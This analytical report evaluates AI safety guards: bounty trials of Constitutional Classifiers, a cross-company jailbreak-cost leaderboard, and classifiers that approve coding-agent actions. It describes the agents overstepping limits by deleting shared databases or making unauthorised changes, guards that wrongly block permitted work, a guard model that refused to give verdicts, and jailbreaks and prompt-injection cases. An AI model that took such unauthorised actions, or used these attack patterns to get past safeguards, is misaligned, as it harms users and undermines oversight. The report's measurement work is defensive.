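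The discovery rate is the number of serious failures per thousand queries, so 13 failures in 695,000 queries is a rate of about 0.019. The rate adjusts for the size of a trial, but not for the effort behind each query. In Anthropic's latest trial, testers sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, so they probably automated many of them. A tester who sends thousands of nearly identical queries can lower the discovery rate while revealing little about the guard.

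The number of hours to the first success is closer to what an attacker would care about. Testers report their hours or researchers estimate them from logs, and both methods are rough. An average over the successful testers also leaves out everyone who gave up. If four people succeed after 50 hours each and 335 others give up after 10 hours each, the average time to success is 50 hours, but the trial took about 890 hours of work per success.

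For automated attacks, a tester can estimate the cost of finding one that works reliably:

cost ≈ price per query × queries needed to test each attack × attacks tried before one works

If a query costs 5 cents, each attack takes ten queries to test, and one attack in 200 works, the expected cost of finding a working attack is $100. The estimate depends on the attacker's tools and skill, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

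### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) have the longest public record of this kind of testing. These guards are named after their "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model generates examples from the rules, and the researchers train the guards on those examples. The original design has separate guards for the input and the answer.

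Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours, and the best estimate is 4,720. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's.

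One report seemed to answer all ten questions. It relied on a fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the guard flagged an answer, so Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. An operator should count such cases, since the user gets the harmful text whichever component is at fault. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report likewise treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

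The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. These raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On an automated test, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the red-teamers spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so their work doesn't show that a guard with so few added refusals can resist skilled people.

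Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, and graders gave feedback on each answer. By Anthropic's count, 339 people got past the guard on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary of the work, reports that testers found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. If this refers to the same challenge, the number is probably smaller because a universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on all eight questions, whereas a person can get through them using several different attacks.

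Further red-teaming exposed weaknesses in the separate input and output guards and led to a 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Cunningham and colleagues first switched to a single exchange classifier, then built a cascade of two such classifiers to reduce computation. In the final system, a first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of an external classifier.

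Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing Claude Opus 4 needs.

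### Checking the failure counts

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Rates are per million queries. The 95% Poisson intervals, calculated for this report from the published counts, show how much a count of rare events could vary by chance. The last column gives the computing that each guard adds, relative to the older design.

| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per million (95% interval) | Live traffic refused | Added computing |
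|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate guards | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in computing are large and don't depend on rare events. The fall in refusals is more modest. The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the version of the older design in the 2026 comparison. Anthropic describes a drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% from the 2025 study.

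The evidence that the newer guards are harder to break is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer serious failures per query than the older design, although the published rates give a ratio of about 2.1. But the exchange classifier had only two failures, and its interval overlaps almost completely with the older design's.

A direct test asks how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. The two systems had 15 failures between them, and the exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both were equally easy to break, it would have about 3.7 of the 15 failures on average. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

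P(*X* ≤ 2) ≈ 0.25, where *X* follows a binomial distribution with 15 trials and probability 0.245

A result at least this favourable would therefore occur about one time in four even if there were no real improvement. The same calculation gives probabilities of about 0.11 for the two-stage cascade and 0.15 for the final system, each compared with the older design. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 failures in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 0.045. This is mild evidence that the newer designs as a group are better, but it doesn't show which of them is best. Anthropic would need about 1.7 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of confirming a twofold difference like the one reported.

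These calculations also treat failures as independent, which they probably aren't. A tester who finds one weakness is likely to find related ones, and a few skilled people may find most of the failures. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show.

The trials also guarded different models, which could have changed the failure rate. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference between the first two models matters little, because the 2025 study found that the classifiers were the main source of protection.

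For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones and their checklists for practice. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively more for universal attacks. The practice material and new rewards would probably help testers find serious failures, so the results may understate the improvement. The new questions could have made the task easier or harder.

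Even the number of queries depends partly on the guard. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who were not really red-teaming. A stricter guard would push more users over that limit, which would add queries to the total and could lower the discovery rate.

The time measurements don't establish which guard is strongest. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, after an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. But the average time to a serious failure was only 33 hours for the cascade. The final system had the longest minimum time of the four, at 30 hours, but it had only one failure, so the minimum is the time that one person took. The fastest of 13 successful attacks would usually be quicker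 than a single successful attack even if the guards were equally strong.

The cascade also shows how much a trial's result depends on who takes part. No tester in Anthropic's bounty found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty result was therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attackers could do. The final system's clean record on universal jailbreaks comes from the same kind of programme, so it may be a poor guide too.

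### The cost of breaking four companies' models

Companies' own trials use different questions, testers and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a leaderboard comparing four companies' models under the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

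The test used 1,500 attacks assembled from 67 components, most of them based on publicly known techniques. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues tested attacks in stages because running every attack on every request would have been too expensive. An attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal. The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one area, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

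| Model | Universal attacks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal attacks, expert's choice (of 500) | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On the two weaker models, the attacks the expert chose were universal far more often than random ones. The share rose from about 6% to 77% on Grok and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini. Someone with experience would therefore spend much less than random search costs on average.

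The search found no universal jailbreak, so the $14,200 is a statistical lower limit. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. The figure is the same for both models, so it does not show which is harder to break.

The dollar amounts also depend on the method of calculation. The average cost is FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal attacks found. It was $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement. Accounting for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of checking that an attack is reliable raises the figure to $206. The cost is $954 for an attacker who skips the quick first check and tests every attack in full. All the methods give the same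 ranking of Grok, Gemini and the two stronger models.

The large gap between models does not appear in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four. The announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every area is therefore overstated. The scoring may be part of the reason none was found. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 responses labelled by people, and the graders missed 33% of the successful biology answers. An attack that worked on every biology request would then score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Attacks could still reach that threshold, since the graders recorded ten universal biological attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other areas the graders missed between 11% and 27%, so those counts are probably too low as well.

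To keep the cost down, Timm and colleagues chose to fix every attack in advance, so none changes in response to the model's replies. This leaves a large gap in the test, because adaptive attacks, they note, can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed ones stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break, but only weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could resist a patient expert.

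It also measures each company's whole set of safeguards, not just the guard. The researchers sent their attacks through the same interface that customers use, so a refusal could come from the model's own training, a guard on the input or answer, or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. To find out how much the guard contributes, a tester would have to repeat the attacks with the guard switched off, as Sharma and colleagues did in their automated test. Outsiders usually can't do that with a closed model. Timm and colleagues think the strongest results reflect more than a year of work on several layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic.

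In November 2026, Gray Swan, which also tests complete safeguards, found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 6.2% chance of getting past the safeguards of a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. This rate cannot be converted into a cost comparable to FAR.AI's, because a successful attempt need not be a universal jailbreak.

### Buying time, and what happens when people share an attack

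Developers argue that a guard succeeds if it makes attacks take more effort and gives the company time to respond. They don't claim that their guards are unbreakable. There is good evidence that the effort required can rise quickly. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk (Davies, 2025), described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute still broke every system it tested. More capable models were not much harder to break, and Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

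Anthropic's 2025 report gives the most detailed version of the argument. The company assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Meanwhile, it pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, watches forums and black markets for them, and searches past conversations with slower, stronger classifiers. It can often change its guards within 1 to 10 days. Anthropic therefore expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days.

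To test how well quick updates work, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a guard on variations of the earlier ones. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. False alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Creating the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The later prompts already existed when Anthropic trained the guard, so the test doesn't show how long attackers would need to get past the new guard.

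A jailbreak that works only occasionally is less useful to an attacker who needs help over a long period. If a project needed new advice on 40 different days, a jailbreak that worked on one day in ten would provide it on about four of them. But a person could ask dozens of questions in one afternoon and save the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely than prolonged use, but is not confident.

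The company can also respond only to attacks it knows about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private could use it for longer than Anthropic estimates for public ones.

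Jailbreaks also often make the model's answers worse, which adds to the defence. Two attacks on the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. In the public challenge, successful answers to seven of the eight questions scored between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's average, but this may overstate the loss, because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it. On the remaining question, their answers scored higher than the unguarded model's. Timm and colleagues also cite more recent research in which the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

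The main objection to measuring a guard by the money and time needed to break it is that only one person has to spend them. If somebody spends $14,200 finding a universal jailbreak and a thousand people use it, the cost is $14.20 each. Anthropic's report treats a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most important threat, and the company's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, rates a jailbreak as more serious if it works on many tasks or is easy to obtain.

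Using somebody else's attack can still take work. In the public challenge, people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth. Answering the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the graders, which a real attacker would not have. Reusing an attack seems to take much less work against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where FAR.AI's universal attacks worked without any adjustment on at least three-quarters of the requests in an area.

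An attacker can also switch to a different model. If two models can help equally with a cyberattack, but one costs $58 to break and the other more than $14,200, the stronger guard mostly protects its own company's product. The guard prevents more harm when its model can do something dangerous that the others cannot.

An attack can have serious consequences without being universal. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company suspended access to both for all users. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted the controls as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal". Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

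The severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards allows for such cases. It rates an attack by how widely it works, how easily people can find it, how much it adds to existing tools, and how much effort it takes to use. A narrow attack can still get a high rating if, for example, it reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A red-teaming trial that counts only universal jailbreaks would not count a narrow attack as a failure, however serious its result.

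## Checking the actions of AI agents

A guard that watches an AI agent has to judge what the agent is about to do, such as running a command, sending a message or spending money. Harmful actions often involve no harmful language. For example, a request to pay a supplier $500 may look the same whether the user approved the invoice or the agent is acting on a fake email. The guard therefore has to check what the user authorised and what happened earlier in the task.

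Late verdicts are also a bigger problem with agents than in chat, because flagging a deletion afterwards doesn't restore the data. *StepShield* cites a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during a routine migration. Its actions looked harmless until the data was lost.

### What the guard needs to see

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent finds a database called "reports_old" and is about to delete it. Despite the name, two other teams still use it.

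A guard that receives only a command to delete a database cannot tell whether the deletion is acceptable. It also needs the user's own words, any standing rules about what the agent may change, and facts about the database, such as who owns it. It needs the agent's earlier steps too, because the same command would be harmless if the agent had created the database ten minutes earlier for a test. If the agent puts the command in a script and runs it, the guard has to read the script.

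Developers disagree about how much of an agent's activity to show the guard. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a classifier to approve or block actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The explanations could mislead the classifier, and the results could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. OpenAI says the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, receives command results and some of the agent's messages.

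In the database example, the owner's name might appear only in the result of an earlier query, which Claude Code's classifier would not receive. The classifier could still block the deletion. "Tidy up the project" doesn't mention databases, so the deletion was the agent's own choice, and the classifier is instructed to treat such choices as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### Checking plans, actions and whole records

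The guard could check the agent's plan before work starts. This takes only one check, and people seem to examine plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. But a plan to "remove unused files and services" would not have named the database, because the agent had not found it yet.

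Checking each action lets the guard intervene just before harm occurs, when it can see the target of the command. The main drawback is the number of checks, since a guard that takes one second per verdict adds more than three minutes to a task of 200 actions. Some harm is also hard to recognise in any single action. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder and upload the folder twenty steps later.

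A guard that reads the whole record after the task has the most evidence. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* notes that an agent can return a correct and harmless answer after accessing resources without permission, so a check of the answer alone would miss the violation. But for the shared database, a check at the end comes too late unless the system can undo the deletion. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back every command that the guard blocks. An email cannot be rolled back once somebody has read it, so irreversible actions need a check before they run.

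### Misses and interruptions over a whole task

The miss rate per action is the share of harmful actions that the guard approves. The miss rate per task is the share of tasks containing a harmful action in which the harm happens, and it can be much higher or lower than the rate per action. Suppose a guard misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent. If a task contains three separate harmful deletions, at least one gets through 43% of the time. If the harm requires three actions in a row, such as finding a password, logging in and copying data, the guard must miss all three for the harm to happen, which occurs 0.5% of the time. If the guard always missed either all three actions or none, both task miss rates would be 17%.

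False alarms add up over a task as they do over a conversation. At a false-positive rate of 0.5% per action, the chance of at least one in a harmless task of 200 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

if errors are independent. To keep this below 5%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.026%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because a guard that distrusts one deployment command may block it repeatedly in some tasks and block nothing in others. Fewer tasks would then have a false alarm, but those tasks would have several.

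A blocked action doesn't always interrupt a person. When Claude Code blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually looks for another way to do the job. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Testers should therefore count blocks and interruptions separately.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a reviewing model denies actions by Codex at OpenAI, and how often the agent then stops to ask the user. In a typical 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work without asking for approval. The reviewing model checks the other 720 and denies 7. The agent finds an alternative in 4 of those cases and asks the user in 3. If these events were spread evenly, a task of 200 actions would have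 a 13% chance of a denial and a 6% chance of an interruption. With manual approval, the same task would interrupt the user about 14 times.

### Whether the alarm comes before the harm

*StepShield* measures whether a guard flags misbehaving coding agents in time, which recall doesn't show. Language models generated its 9,429 records of agents from 127 patterns of real incidents and observed failures. People marked the step where each misbehaving agent first went wrong. The early intervention rate is the share of detected cases in which the first alarm comes at that step or within the next three. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all misbehaving agents that the guard flags in time.

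One rule-based guard had a recall of 86% but an early intervention rate of 23%, so it flagged about 20% of misbehaving agents in time. Its timing was no better than chance. More than three-quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, so most of its apparent successes were false alarms in tasks where the agent later misbehaved. A detector that judged the meaning of each step had an early intervention rate of 89%.

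Three steps is too long a window for some harms. If the first wrong step deletes a database, an alarm one step later counts as early in this measure but doesn't prevent the deletion. To address this, a tester can mark the irreversible actions in advance and count a success only if the guard blocks them before they run.

### How chat guards do on agent records

Guards trained on chat perform very badly at judging an agent's behaviour. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, generated 1,000 records of agents using tools, averaging nine turns each. Each record has one label for the agent's behaviour as a whole, and people checked all the labels. Of the records, 503 are labelled safe and 497 unsafe. In one unsafe record, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a verification step and post an unverified summary to a chat channel.

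The table shows some of the results. The false-positive rates follow from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Type | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Chat guard | 0.4% | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Chat guard | 3.8% | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Chat guard | 30.9% | About 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 71.0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 87.1% | 40% |
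| AgentDoG | Agent guard | 88.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General model | 89.5% | About 99% |

Qwen3Guard caught two of the 497 unsafe records, although it was among the best guards for ordinary harmful prompts in both large comparisons described earlier. The small general model Llama 3.1 had the highest recall only because it flagged nearly everything. AgentDoG was trained on agent records, and its developers built ATBench with the same method as its training data, according to *AgentDoG* (2026). They kept the test records out of training, but the test probably still favours AgentDoG. Even so, AgentDoG flagged most of the safe records.

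Part of the problem may be that chat guards were never trained on this kind of input. *UniGuard* tested this by taking 1,000 cases from public chat datasets, rewriting them as conversations and agent records, and training the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) on all the versions. The training raised the guard's F1 on ATBench from 9.8% to 66.4% and lowered its average F1 on ordinary prompts and responses by only 0.35 points.

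UniGuard's large gain in F1, to 66.4%, doesn't alone show that it can tell safe agents from unsafe ones. A guard that flagged every ATBench record would get the same F1, with a precision of 49.7% and a recall of 100%. UniGuard's calibration error also fell from 49% to 8%, but that isn't proof either, because a guard that gave every record a 50% chance of being unsafe would be almost perfectly calibrated on a test set that is about half unsafe. UniGuard's recall and false-positive rate would be much better evidence.

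### Judging one action at a time

A guard that does well on finished records may do badly on single actions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on both. The finished records came from ATBench and two older sets, R-Judge (564 records) and ASSE-Security (817 records). The single actions came from TS-Bench, which *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues) introduced to test how well guards judge an action before it runs. The table gives the average share of correct verdicts.

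| Guard | Finished records | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 74% | 53% |
| TS-Guard | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 81% |
| StepGuard | 83% | 85% |

TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained on single actions, judged such actions much better than AgentDoG did. StepGuard learned from pairs of records that are identical up to a risky point, where the agent acts unsafely in only one of them. When Zheng and colleagues ran StepGuard inside working agents on two prompt-injection tests, it cut the success rate of attacks by 77%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on stored actions because it includes what the agent does after the guard blocks an action.

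Chat guards judged single actions fairly well when the request was openly harmful. On that part of TS-Bench, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 were right 80% and 82% of the time, compared with 74% for StepGuard. On the part based on instructions hidden in tool results, Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of zero. A chat guard can therefore still screen user requests, but it needs help catching harmful actions that follow innocent requests.

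*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge authorisation by keeping each operation the same and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, an agent's right to issue refunds might be active in one version and cancelled in another. Three security experts labelled the versions. On a test set with 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases, Qwen3Guard allowed all the permitted operations and 72 of the forbidden ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the general model Qwen3.5-27B judged all 160 correctly.

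On a harder set of 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B made 11 errors, while gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. When gpt-oss-safeguard was used as a second check after Qwen3.5-27B, it removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests.

A broken guard can also look safe, because most systems block an action when the guard gives no readable verdict. In one test of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, no forbidden operations ran, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones did. After Jing and colleagues forced the verdicts into a fixed format, 71 of the permitted operations ran, and still none of the forbidden ones did. Testers should report missing verdicts separately from correct blocks.

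### Developers' figures for coding agents

Claude Code and Codex are the best-documented products that use such guards on real work. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026. In auto mode, a cascade classifier checks every action except read-only ones and edits inside the project. A fast filter runs first, and a slower reasoning step reviews what the filter flags.

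On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the false-positive rate was 8.5% for the filter alone and 0.4% for the full cascade. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 55% of tasks with 200 checked actions. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block of any kind. This share may be lower because typical sessions are much shorter or because errors cluster.

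The table lists the published miss rates and the number of real incidents behind each one.

| Product and date | What the guard had to catch | Items | Miss rate | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Actions beyond what employees wanted | 52 | 17% | 52 |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0 |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands planted in a study | 1,053 | 11% | 0 |
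| Claude Code, August 2026 | Attacks written by Apollo Research | Not given | 7% | 0 |
| Codex, April 2026 | Generated actions beyond the user's request | Not given | 9.7% | 0 |
| Codex, April 2026 | Generated prompt-injection cases | Not given | 0.7% | 0 |

Only the first figure comes from real incidents, and it represents about 9 misses in 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The request to tidy up a project could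 lead to the same error.

Trębacz and colleagues used generated cases for Codex because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real actions that users had approved. This is a good measure of how rarely the reviewer blocks actions that users want, but a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was safe.

In one study, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The participants refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People may be more careful with their own code than in a test environment where nothing is at stake, but the gap is so large that auto mode probably does better than people who approve requests out of habit. The study doesn't compare auto mode with careful human review, which Anthropic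 still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is closer to what an operator wants to know than any miss rate. But a language model graded the harm, and the announcement doesn't include the number of sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work people do in each.

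Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result depends more on the models' own resistance than on the guard. Codex's reviewer made a larger difference in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on.

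### An independent test with vague instructions

Guards did far worse in an independent test where users didn't state a task's limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task has a list of what the agent may change. None of the harmful actions were real incidents, but the agents proposed them without any attacker.

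The researchers then added one sentence to each request to specify what the agent was allowed to access or change, and had the guards check the same actions again.

| Product | Unauthorised actions | Approved, original request | Approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
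| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2% |

There was no clear evidence that any of the three guards could tell authorised from unauthorised actions when given the original requests. The samples are small, and the verdicts vary from run to run. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted Claude Code's 24 unauthorised actions with the original requests, its guard approved 10 of them in one run and 16 in another.

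The high miss rates partly reflect disagreement about unstated rules. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule that the action broke was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files without saying to delete only their own. No guard has access to such a rule, though a cautious one could block the deletion or ask the user first.

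A stronger model didn't reliably help. Replacing the guard model in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused to give any verdict at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Facts about the target helped only when the guard was also given the limits. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, guards given the limits but not the results of earlier commands missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number, while guards given both missed 4%. For the shared database, the guard would likewise need both the rule "delete only what belongs to this project" and the query result that names the owner.

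Clear limits helped the agents even more than they helped the guards. With the original requests, Claude Code made unauthorised changes in 10% of its tasks, Codex in 42% and Qwen Code in 19%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action. An operator could therefore prevent many of these failures by writing down what the agent may change, before spending money on a better guard.

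Codex's guard sometimes approved an action even when it judged that the user had probably not authorised it. In one run where the user's limits were stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. If an operator wants the user's limits to be binding, the approval rules have to specify that low risk doesn't make up for missing permission.

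## Estimating misses in live use

In live use, a guard's operator learns about false alarms much more easily than about misses. Reviewers read what the guard flags, and users complain when it wrongly blocks them. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, receiving 398,000 appeals and reversing 42,000 bans. But a user who got help with a crime won't report the miss, and nobody labels the exchanges that the guard let through.

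Even the record of false alarms is incomplete. The reversals amount to 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans, because there was only one appeal for every 29 bans. Some of the other bans may also have been mistakes. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to a guard's verdict, such as use from an unsupported region.

Counting flags doesn't help much either. If a guard caught 100 harmful exchanges last week and 50 this week, people may have sent half as many harmful requests, or they may have found a wording that the guard often misses. To tell which, somebody has to look at the unflagged traffic.

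### Running the guard silently

Operators can estimate misses before the guard goes into service by running a silent trial. The system records the guard's verdicts on real traffic but doesn't block anything or warn anyone. Reviewers can then read complete exchanges, including the model's answers to prompts the guard would have blocked, and see whether the model refused those prompts on its own.

Users get no feedback from a silent guard, so they have no reason to rephrase their requests. The trial therefore shows fairly well how the guard handles current traffic, but it probably overstates how well the guard will do against people who keep trying after a block.

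Any guards already in service should stay on, since the new one blocks nothing during the trial, but they can distort its measured recall. Suppose people send 100 harmful requests, the old guard blocks 80, and the new one flags 10 of the remaining 20. Its recall seems to be 50%. But it might also have flagged 75 of the 80 blocked requests, which would make its recall 85%. The operator needs the first figure to decide whether to add the new guard, and the second to decide whether to replace the old one. The trial should therefore also record whether the new guard flags the requests that the old one blocks.

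The share of traffic that a guard flags, such as 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, puts an upper limit on false alarms but gives no information about misses.

### Estimating recall from two samples

To estimate recall, reviewers label a random sample of flagged exchanges and another of unflagged ones. They apply the product's own policy and don't see the guard's verdicts. Suppose the guard checks 1,000,000 exchanges and flags 10,000, and the reviewers get these results:

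| | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful in sample | Exchanges per reviewed item | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 | 495 |

The reviewers read one in 20 of the flagged exchanges but only one in 495 of the others, so each harmful exchange in the second sample has to count for much more. With these weights, the estimate is

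recall = caught / (caught + missed) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 495) ≈ 67%

Without them, the reviewers would have 50 catches and one miss, and recall would appear to be 98%.

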